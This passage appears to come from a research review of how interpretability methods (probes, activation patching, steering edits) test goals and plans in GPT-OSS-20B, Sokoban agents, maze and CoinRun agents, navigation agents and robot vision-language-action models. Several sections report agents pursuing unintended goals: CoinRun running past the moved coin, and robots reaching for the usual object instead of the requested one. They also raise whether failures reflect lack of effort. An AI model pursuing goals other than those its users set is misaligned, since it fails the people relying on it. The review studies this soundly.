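But the share of correct moves has to rise as the number of candidates grows, because a move that is correct for one candidate stays correct when others are added. In an empty room, if the only candidate goal is above and to the right, "up" and "right" are correct. Adding a second candidate below and to the left makes all four moves correct. If each of three unrelated maps had a 50% chance of making a given wrong move count as correct, at least one of them would do so 87.5% of the time. Real candidates lie close together, so the increase should be smaller, but some increase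 is certain even if the model doesn't use the map. In an earlier version of the paper, Arghal and colleagues decided against such a test for a similar reason, calling it "a rather loose evaluation".

A more informative test would weight each candidate by the probability the probe gives it and use the weighted map to predict the model's next move. The extra candidates would then lower the score whenever they spread the prediction over moves the model doesn't make.

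### Decoding a plan

The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten moves from the same three tokens. Their decoder is a small Transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, and it outputs all ten moves at once. If it chose them one at a time, it could work out plausible later moves from its earlier guesses, so the plan might come from the decoder instead of the model. They trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others.

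The score is the share of runs in which the first N moves are all correct. The best decoder, which had two layers, got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after reasoning and 41.5% of the time from those recorded before it. Guessing would get 25%. For sequences of five moves, the decoder did better with the activations from before reasoning, getting 7.3% of sequences right, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a coarse plan that reasoning narrows down to the next move.

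Random guessing is too weak a baseline for sequences, since routes often continue in a straight line. A decoder could read the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and repeat it. If each move matched the one before it 65% of the time, this would get five moves right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or 7.4%, of runs. A decoder that produces all the moves at once could do the same, because it can use the same information about direction for every move. A fair baseline would be the best score possible from the first move alone.

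A decoder that can read the positions of the agent and the goal might work out part of the route itself. The model also reasons again before every move, so its later moves needn't follow a plan it had at the start. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes standards for studying how language models represent the future, notes that the full input constrains a deterministic model's later activations. It therefore recommends comparing any decoded plan with what one could reconstruct from the input. For the grids, this could mean giving the same decoder the text of the grid instead of the model's activations.

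The 66.5% figure also matters for interpreting the cognitive maps. By the end of its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gives one move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder gets that move wrong a third of the time. The model can still attend to its written reasoning, so the three tokens needn't fully encode the choice. A probe at these tokens can therefore miss information that is available to the model, possibly including information about the walls and the goal.

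### The goal is in the prompt

The prompt marks the goal with a G and instructs the model to go there. Any model that processes the text well will probably have some information about where the G is. A model told to avoid the G would need that information too. The probe also finds most of the walls, but that doesn't show that the model is trying to reach a wall. Finding the goal on the map shows that the model has information it could use to get there, but not that it aims to, since the same map is compatible with many goals.

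To show that the model uses the map, researchers have to change the map and see whether the model's moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations in one run with those from another. None of their 456 single-layer patches changed the model's behaviour. Patching all the layers together did, but this also replaces everything else in those activations, so it doesn't show that the map caused the change.

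The map may still be relevant even though the single-layer patches failed. The original grid is still in the prompt, so later layers can read it again, and the model can reread it while it reasons. A patch at three tokens may have too little influence compared with the text. Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble steering this model in grid worlds, where targeted edits did no better than random ones.

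Other studies have found that models often do not use the information a probe can read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network representing the objects, but patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, even though probes could read little about the count there.

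*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated what a single probe can read from what the model uses. The probe reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations whether a statement is true. The researchers broke the probe down into smaller features and removed some of them from the activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model reversed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed it in 6%, and removing random ones in 1%. Some of what a probe reads may therefore guide behaviour while the rest does not, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which.

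### Repairing the map

Some of these questions could be answered without rerunning the model, because Arghal and colleagues have published their test runs and the probe's predictions. For each wrong move, a researcher could take the errors in the decoded positions from a step on a different grid of the same size and wall density, and apply them to the real positions. The resulting map would be as inaccurate as the decoded one but unrelated to the move. Repeating this a thousand times would give the recovery rate expected by chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control, shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a model's reasoning, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the position.

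A map with the true positions but no inner walls would be another useful comparison. If it recovered as many wrong moves as the decoded map, the simplest explanation would be that the model tends to head straight for the goal, and the decoded map would add nothing to that explanation. The multi-candidate maps need the same two comparisons, with the same number of candidates.

If the decoded map did better than these alternatives, the next step would be to correct the model's supposed mistake. The simplest way is to return to a position where the model made a wrong move and add a sentence to the prompt giving the coordinates of the agent and the goal. The sentence adds no new information because the grid's rows and columns are already numbered. Since the model's choices are partly random, some moves will improve by chance, and rerunning the same positions with a sentence about two irrelevant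 squares would control for this. If the model moved wrongly because it misplaced the agent or the goal, the true coordinates should help most in the cases that the decoded map had recovered.

Editing the activations would be a more direct test, but the model must not be able to reread the grid. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) prevented similar rereading by blanking out small GPT-2 models' activations for the directions they had read, starting at different layers. One model no longer needed these activations from layer 8 onwards, which suggests that it had already gathered the information into an internal map. Other models still relied on them.

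To test whether GPT-OSS-20B's internal map guides its moves, a researcher could use pairs of grids that differ only in the position of the goal and call for different first moves. The model would have to answer without reasoning, and the researcher would blank out the activations for the grid from the earliest layer where doing so still lets the model choose correctly. The researcher would then change only the part of the remaining activations that encodes the goal's position, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. If the model went towards the new position, and took a different route when the walls required it, this would be good evidence that the map guides its moves. Similar edits have already worked in smaller networks trained on mazes and puzzles.

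The grids could also contain two marked squares, with instructions to go to one and ignore the other. Both squares should appear on the map, but only moving the target on the map should redirect the model. If the instructions were swapped, only moving the other square should redirect it. If moving either square redirected the model equally, its moves would depend on marked squares in general, much as they may have depended on the useless key.

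Correcting the map would probably still leave some wrong moves, especially in the mazes, where the decoded map recovers only 37.4% of mistakes. Those failures could come from weak planning or from a lack of effort. To separate the two, researchers could ask the model only to write out the shortest route through the same maze, then check whether it follows that route when moving one step at a time.

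## Sokoban and maze agents: editing plans and goals inside a network

Editing activations can show whether a network uses the information that a probe reads from it. Such edits failed on GPT-OSS-20B but have worked on smaller networks trained on a single game. Researchers have changed an agent's plan in the puzzle game Sokoban and partly redirected another agent in a maze.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

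In Sokoban, the player walks into boxes to push them onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved and can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 by 8 playing area. The agent gets a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

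*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent for such puzzles called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is a recurrent network, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next. The usual version has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board.

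The DRC agent learned by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, while networks with built-in structures for planning solved between 56% and 84%. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time by making it wait a few steps at the start of each one.

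Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, but an agent that has learned complicated rules of thumb might behave the same way, as with the two-step task. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. This doesn't require a separate model of the world, so even a model-free agent can qualify.

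### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and they probed for two pieces of information about each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never, which means that the agent won't do so before the level ends. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers knew them only once the level was over.

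Bush and colleagues' main probe is linear and reads only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, so it has 160 weights, 32 for each of five answers. A probe this small can't solve Sokoban by itself, so the worry about Arghal and colleagues' larger non-linear probe applies less here. Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw contents of the same square, and the probes that read the agent's activations did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the baseline a lot but hardly helped the activation probes, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square's own position.

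The baseline is easy to beat because the contents of a few squares are little help in predicting where a box will end up. The probe's small size is better evidence that the agent, not the probe, worked out the route.

The decoded directions, drawn on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked its way to another box. It switched to a longer route within a few ticks. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found a different target for one of them.

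The plans also improved with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the plans decoded at later ticks matched its eventual moves better.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them. Bush and colleagues picked their examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, and a plan can improve without any comparison of alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for such a comparison in their own DRC agent but could not read a value for each plan from its activations. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

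### Steering the agent

To test whether the plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues used the probe's weights to edit it:

new activations at a square = old activations + the probe's weights for the chosen answer

They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

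| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often. Their success rate on the agent's route varied widely between random sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets may have steered the agent away from the short route just by disturbing the squares along it. Such disturbance can't explain the results for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's weights succeeded about twenty times as often as random weights.

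The edits also specified only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded plan changed along the whole route. We wouldn't expect this if the decoded plan were only a by-product of decisions the agent made elsewhere in the network.

Bush and colleagues also tried steering the agent towards the solution in levels it normally fails, and took the results as further evidence that its plans guide its actions. Such edits could help separate ability from effort. If correcting one part of a plan lets an agent complete a level, the agent was probably already aiming at the solution but had planned badly.

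### Easy to read, hard to steer by

Bush and colleagues ran their edits on simple levels that they had designed by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels from the standard collection and a more exact edit, which makes the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's output for the chosen direction to a set level. The probe's accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to whether an edit would work:

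| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Changing the network's representation of which box comes next hardly ever changed what the agent did, although the probe's F1 score alone would suggest that this information is an important part of the agent's plan. The F1 score runs up to 100 and combines how many of a probe's detections are correct with how many of the true cases it finds.

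Some edits failed because they called for pushing a box to a place where it would get stuck, which the agent often would not do. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box. By this standard, edits to box directions worked 82.5% of the time and edits to the agent's own direction worked 20.7% of the time.

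### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. Every step reduces its reward, so the circle would count as a series of mistakes under a measure like Arghal and colleagues' share of optimal moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was giving itself time to plan.

Several results support this. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at the same point in other levels, and then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited instead of circling.

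Most of the circles therefore served the goal, although they looked aimless. But the agent also circles after it makes a level unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. An observer who recorded only its steps could easily confuse the two kinds of circling.

Planning can also continue while the agent makes progress. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared newer Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The four-layer network started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer one caught up over the next few moves and solved nearly as many levels.

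### How the plan gets made

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual channels. One channel, for example, is active at squares from which the agent will push a box down. They found 59 such "path channels" among the network's 96. When they deleted what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they did the same to a random 37 of the path channels, the rate still fell by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

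This discovery explains why some of the earlier edits were so weak. The probes gave weight to the path channels but also to other channels that were only correlated with them. Directly editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, up from 20.7% with the probe. A failed edit may therefore mean that researchers changed the wrong numbers, not that the agent doesn't use the information. This is another reason not to conclude too much from the failed patches on GPT-OSS-20B.

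The connections between path channels extend each route by about a square at a time. Where a route runs into a wall, the network produces negative numbers. These spread back along the route and weaken it until another can replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers positive. In one level, the agent then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit stopped the agent from dropping part of a plan in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. This is stronger evidence of evaluation than Bush and colleagues' examples, because it shows that the agent drops a route in response to an internal signal that it is blocked.

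The agent in the same study had trained on 10 by 10 boards and could solve long zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15, because its plans faded as they got longer. Strengthening by 20% the connections that maintain and extend plans let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 without any new training. The agent had evidently failed the larger levels for lack of ability, since the edit added no information about what to aim for.

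Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. The training reward favours short solutions because each step is penalised, but the network doesn't seem to compare the lengths of routes. It picks whichever route connects the box to the target first, which is usually the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

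Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent really values a plan that is close to completion. But one could also say that it values short routes and finds them by a quick method that goes wrong only if someone draws most of a long route for it. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, and even a detailed account of the mechanism doesn't remove it here.

The account is also incomplete. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason. The main mechanisms appeared in four more networks that the researchers trained separately, but all four were DRC agents playing Sokoban.

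### Belief, plan or goal

Suppose a mouse is walking towards some cheese, and we can edit its brain. If we change its belief about where the cheese is, it will go to the wrong place, and it may turn back when it finds nothing there. If we change its plan, it will take a different route but still end up at the cheese. If we change its goal, it will still know where the cheese is but head for something else, such as water. If we then block its route to the water, it will look for another.

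The Sokoban edits changed the agent's plan rather than its goal. In Bush and colleagues' successful trials, the agent still put every box on a target but took longer. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped forcing a bad one on it. That would be unlikely if they had changed its goal.

None of these studies gave the agent a goal other than putting boxes on targets. Some of the agent's channels mark where the targets are, and it builds its routes backwards from those squares. Moving such a mark might well make the agent push boxes to an empty square, but the most natural interpretation would be that it had a false belief about where the target is, rather than a new goal.

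### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can change what an agent pursues by training it differently, sometimes by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agent that Ward and colleagues use as an example. After the coin was moved, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but kept running to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They would have called it a failure of capability if the agent had died or got stuck.

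The number of coins collected doesn't separate the two. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not go out of its way for the coin, so its small advantage could have come from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method to draw the distinction formally on a small grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system that kept going to the goal's old position was an "agent". The probability was only 0.07 for a system that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it requires a sensible list of possible goals.

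More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that random variation alone can still leave agents with the wrong goal in grid worlds. Concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score was more reliable.

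The CoinRun agent also shows that reading an agent's goal from one part of its network can lead to wrong predictions of its behaviour. The agent has an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had also favoured positions near the wall, the agent should have stayed there, but it walked straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

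### Moving the cheese inside the network

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 area at that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

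In about 5,000 mazes where the two paths divided, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path. They conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that seeing cheese nearby makes it more likely to pursue it.

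Mini and colleagues found that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from a different maze and checked the mouse's most likely move where the paths divided. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

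They then edited a single activation out of 32,768, setting it to a high value at a chosen position in one of these channels. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each correct move on the way to the chosen square and averaged them as a geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

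In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. The difference compounds over a long path. At ten steps, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of reaching the target square without a wrong move, and 0.695 means 2.6%. Both edits therefore gave only partial control. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest targets.

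Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal and the edits as retargeting it, but the results fit a change of belief at least as well. With activations from another maze, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in that maze. A mouse with the same interest in cheese but a false belief about its location would do the same.

The same goes for their "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but Mini and colleagues found that this often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. A mouse that walks past the cheese may have lost interest in it or may be unable to see it. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

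A second vector comes closer to changing a goal. Mini and colleagues calculated it from pairs of mazes that differed in how far up the mouse could go at the top right. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, so it may have shifted the balance between the mouse's two goals. But it could also have changed where the network represents the corner. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

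It may be impossible to separate belief from goal in a network that uses its information about cheese in only one way. A better test would be a mouse that seeks cheese on one signal and avoids it on another. Moving the cheese in the mouse's internal map should make it approach the new location on the first signal and avoid that location on the second. Changing its goal would instead make it avoid the cheese even on the first signal, while its map stayed the same.

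*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes edits to an agent that can pursue different goals. The agent learns an internal measure of how similar each place is to its current goal, and tends to head for the nearest place that scores highly, even when a shorter path leads to the goal itself. The researchers made one patch of the environment match the goal on this measure. The agent often detoured into the patch, including on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. The edit changed how the agent rated the patch but left its assigned goal the same. A false belief about the goal's location doesn't fully explain the detours, because an agent that had simply mistaken the patch for its goal would have had little reason to continue to the real one.

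## Robot navigation: maps in the memory of trained agents

The Sokoban agent could see the whole board, but a robot in an unfamiliar house can't see through the walls. It may take a long detour just because it hasn't found the direct route yet. To judge the detour, we need to know what the robot has learned about the house so far.

### Finding the way blind

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots in virtual copies of real houses. At every step, the robot received the target's coordinates and a reading of its own position and heading, but it had no camera or wall sensor. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had 2,000 steps to stop within 20 cm of the target. Its network had a general-purpose memory of 3,072 numbers and no component designed for maps.

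In houses it had never visited, the blind agent reached the target 95.1% of the time. Its path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, averaged 62.9%, with failures counted as zero. An agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses, had a similar success rate (94.0%) but a higher path efficiency (83.0%).

The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, although its reward favoured short paths. The evidence suggests that it lacked information, not that it pursued the target half-heartedly. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of network in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the layout, stopped following walls and took almost perfectly efficient paths. A simple rule of heading for the target and following any wall in the way achieved only 46% efficiency, even with a hint at each wall about which way to turn.

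The blind agent almost always failed without memory, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average. It had also learned to detect collisions from its own movement. A linear probe on its memory identified whether the last action had hit something with 98% accuracy.

### A second agent with the first one's memory

In a 1973 experiment, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. In a similar test, Wijmans and colleagues waited until the blind agent reached its target, then copied its memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to use such memories. They sent the second agent from the same start to the same target. Its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

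The memory explains only part of this gain. The second agent attempted only the journeys that the first had completed, and leaving out the failures raises the first agent's score to about 66%. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%. The fairest estimate of the memory's contribution is therefore 13 percentage points rather than 22. The memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path was no better than an empty one, so the first agent must have learned what to store.

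Much of the benefit came from skipping loops. Of 216 journeys the researchers checked by hand, 62% included at least one loop, and the loops averaged about 8 metres. There is weaker evidence that the second agent also passed through places the first had not visited. On the first agent's less efficient journeys, the second agent's path was on average only 32 cm, or little more than one step, from the nearest point on the first agent's path.

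The same memory was equally useful for travelling back from the target to the start. Its information about the house helped with reaching either place, and the researchers told the second agent which one to go to.

### Drawing the floor plan

The researchers then trained another network to draw a floor plan from the blind agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They compared each plan with the real one:

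map accuracy = area shared by both maps / area covered by either map

The average score was 32.5%, about what two areas of 100 squares each would get if they shared 49 squares. The decoder could partly rely on what houses are usually like. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But a decoder that used an untrained network's memory could learn the same regularities, and it scored only 12.5%.

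For agents with a depth camera, the untrained memory did slightly better on this measure (42.9% against 40.1%) but worse on another measure of accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see may keep only a sparse map and fill in the details by looking. A poor decoded map is therefore not a sign of poor navigation, let alone of weak commitment to the target.

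The blind agent's memory also helps to interpret its detours. A decoder could predict its position ten steps ahead better than chance, but made large errors further ahead when the agent was going to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not take a path it knew to be a dead end. The agent probably turned back because of something it had just discovered. The agent also tended to forget such detours, so its goal influenced what it remembered.

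These results revealed no new goal to the researchers, who had supplied the target's coordinates. The floor plan showed only where the agent could walk.

Similar limits apply to related work. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022), probes read from agents' activations which places they could reach and whether the target was visible. The agents had to find either a given point or a given type of object, so they were again given their target. Switching off individual neurons dramatically changed their behaviour. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) found that disturbing the most informative parts of a maze agent's activity sharply worsened its navigation. These results show that the agents depended on what the researchers disturbed, but not whether the disturbance affected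 an agent's map, its plan or its goal.

### A robot in a real building

The blind agent's sensors and movements were perfectly accurate, which is never true of a real robot. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a fast-moving physical robot over 262 journeys in a real environment, and report a real-world success rate of 92.5%. They looked for four kinds of information in its network:

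| Information | What they found |
|---|---|
| Layout | A map of a 3 by 3 metre area |
| Predicted motion | The robot's position and heading up to 20 steps, or about 6 seconds, ahead (measured in simulation) |
| Expected value | An estimate of future reward, which was related to long-term planning |
| Plan | Fairly precise plans over a short period, but no evidence of correct long-term plans |

They call the lack of long-term plans "tunnel vision". Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agents with limited search budgets, a robot with this limitation might drive into a dead end while doing its best to reach the target.

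Even the 6-second figure may overstate how far ahead the robot planned. A moving robot tends to keep moving in the same direction, so a decoder could predict much of its path from its current speed and heading. To show that the robot had planned a turn, the decoder would have to predict the turn before the robot began it and before the surroundings made it obvious.

Here too, the researchers gave the robot its target as coordinates. They also built the target's position relative to the robot into its training. Finding that position inside the network would therefore show that the training had worked, but it would not be independent evidence of what the robot was trying to reach.

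Real robots can also fail in ways that look like a lack of goal-directedness. If a robot's estimate of its heading is off by 5 degrees, then after 10 metres it will be about 87 cm to one side of where it should be, and may stop there as if it had arrived. If it travels at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to react, it will go 30 cm past a turning before it responds. Wheels that slip or motors that respond slowly can make it weave, much as the slippery road kept the self-driving car's brakes from working.

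Janny and colleagues tested the effects of delays, the robot's response time, and errors in its estimate of its own motion. Such tests can help distinguish failures with these causes from weak pursuit of the target. If a robot stops in the wrong place, researchers can check whether its position estimate put it at the target. This is the same idea as judging GPT-OSS-20B's moves by its decoded map, but a robot's position estimate is often available without a probe. If the robot wanders, researchers can repeat the journey in simulation without the delay. If it then goes straight to the target, it was probably pursuing the target all along.

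### Robots that reach for the wrong object

Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) could predict from one such model's activations how its surroundings would change from one moment to the next. They interpret this as evidence of an internal world model. An agent could use a world model to pursue many different goals.

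In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), linear probes estimated how close a robot was to completing its task. On new attempts at familiar tasks, the best probe of the robot-control model π0.5 explained 74% of the variation in closeness to completion. But probes of two general image models that had never controlled a robot explained 69% and 67%. Most of the signal therefore seems to be visible in the camera image, so finding it in a robot's network doesn't show that the robot is evaluating its own progress. The probes were also trained on the experimenters' labels of success, so they couldn't have revealed whether the robot had a different goal.

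Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to help choose among 16 possible next movements. The success rate at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. However, the procedure also tried every movement in a simulator and prioritized any that completed the task, so the probe accounts for only part of the improvement.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a robot can have information about a target without pursuing it, in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They took scenes with six objects, in which the robot normally had to pick up one particular object, and asked for a different one that was visible and within reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models whose training also involved predicting future images.

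| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
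| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Every model went for the requested object less often than a robot choosing among the six objects at random, which would do so about 17% of the time. Clumsiness can't be the main reason for π0.5's result in simulation, because when it did go for the requested object, it completed the task 88% of the time (11.5 out of 13.0), slightly more often than with the usual object. Like the CoinRun agent, it kept its skill but applied it to the wrong goal.

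Linear probes nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were applied to the activations for the instruction, which named the object, so their accuracy shows only that the network retained the name. An experimenter who used the probes to infer the robot's goal would usually have been wrong.

The models still used language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on a set of tasks where the scene largely shows what to do, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set where the same scene serves several tasks. The models had apparently learned to rely on the instruction mainly where their training made it necessary.

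A robot can also fail to act on information it has about an object's position. *ProbeAct* (2026) reads an object's three-dimensional position from a robot model's activations and uses that position to correct the arm when the arm drifts away from the object.

### Which object, and where to reach

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) goes beyond probes by copying activations from one run to another in π0.5 and two other models. Suppose that in one run the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In a second run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the banana. The arm should reach left in both runs. If the researchers copy activations that encode "banana" from the second run into the first, the arm should reach right, where the banana is. If the activations encode "left", the arm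 should still reach left.

Copying the early activations for the object's name made the arm switch objects, so these activations determined which object the robot chose. A few later layers have the most influence on the part of the network that produces movements, but copying what these layers pass on shifted the planned path by at most 2.2% of the distance between the two reaches. In other pairs of runs, where the targets were in different places, copying from a single layer of a model called MolmoBot shifted the path by more than 50%. These layers therefore seem to pass on where to reach rather than which object to pick.

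The experiments covered only the first moment of each task, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible positions. To test whole tasks, the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot that kept only 3 of the 36 connections to the part that produces movements. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the original.

These edits come closer to separating a goal from a belief than the ones in the cheese maze. Changing the activations for the object's name redirected the arm even when the scene didn't change, while changing the early activations for the image altered where the robot registered the objects. But the experimenters still supplied the target as a word. The edits show how that word leads to a movement and don't reveal any goal beyond it.

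The object's name had much more influence here than in Jiang and colleagues' study, although both studies included π0.5. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues' models received extra training on their particular scenes. Before that training, π0.5's activations for the instruction were grouped mainly by the requested object, and afterwards those in the middle layers were grouped mainly by scene. Models also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in the instruction, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found.

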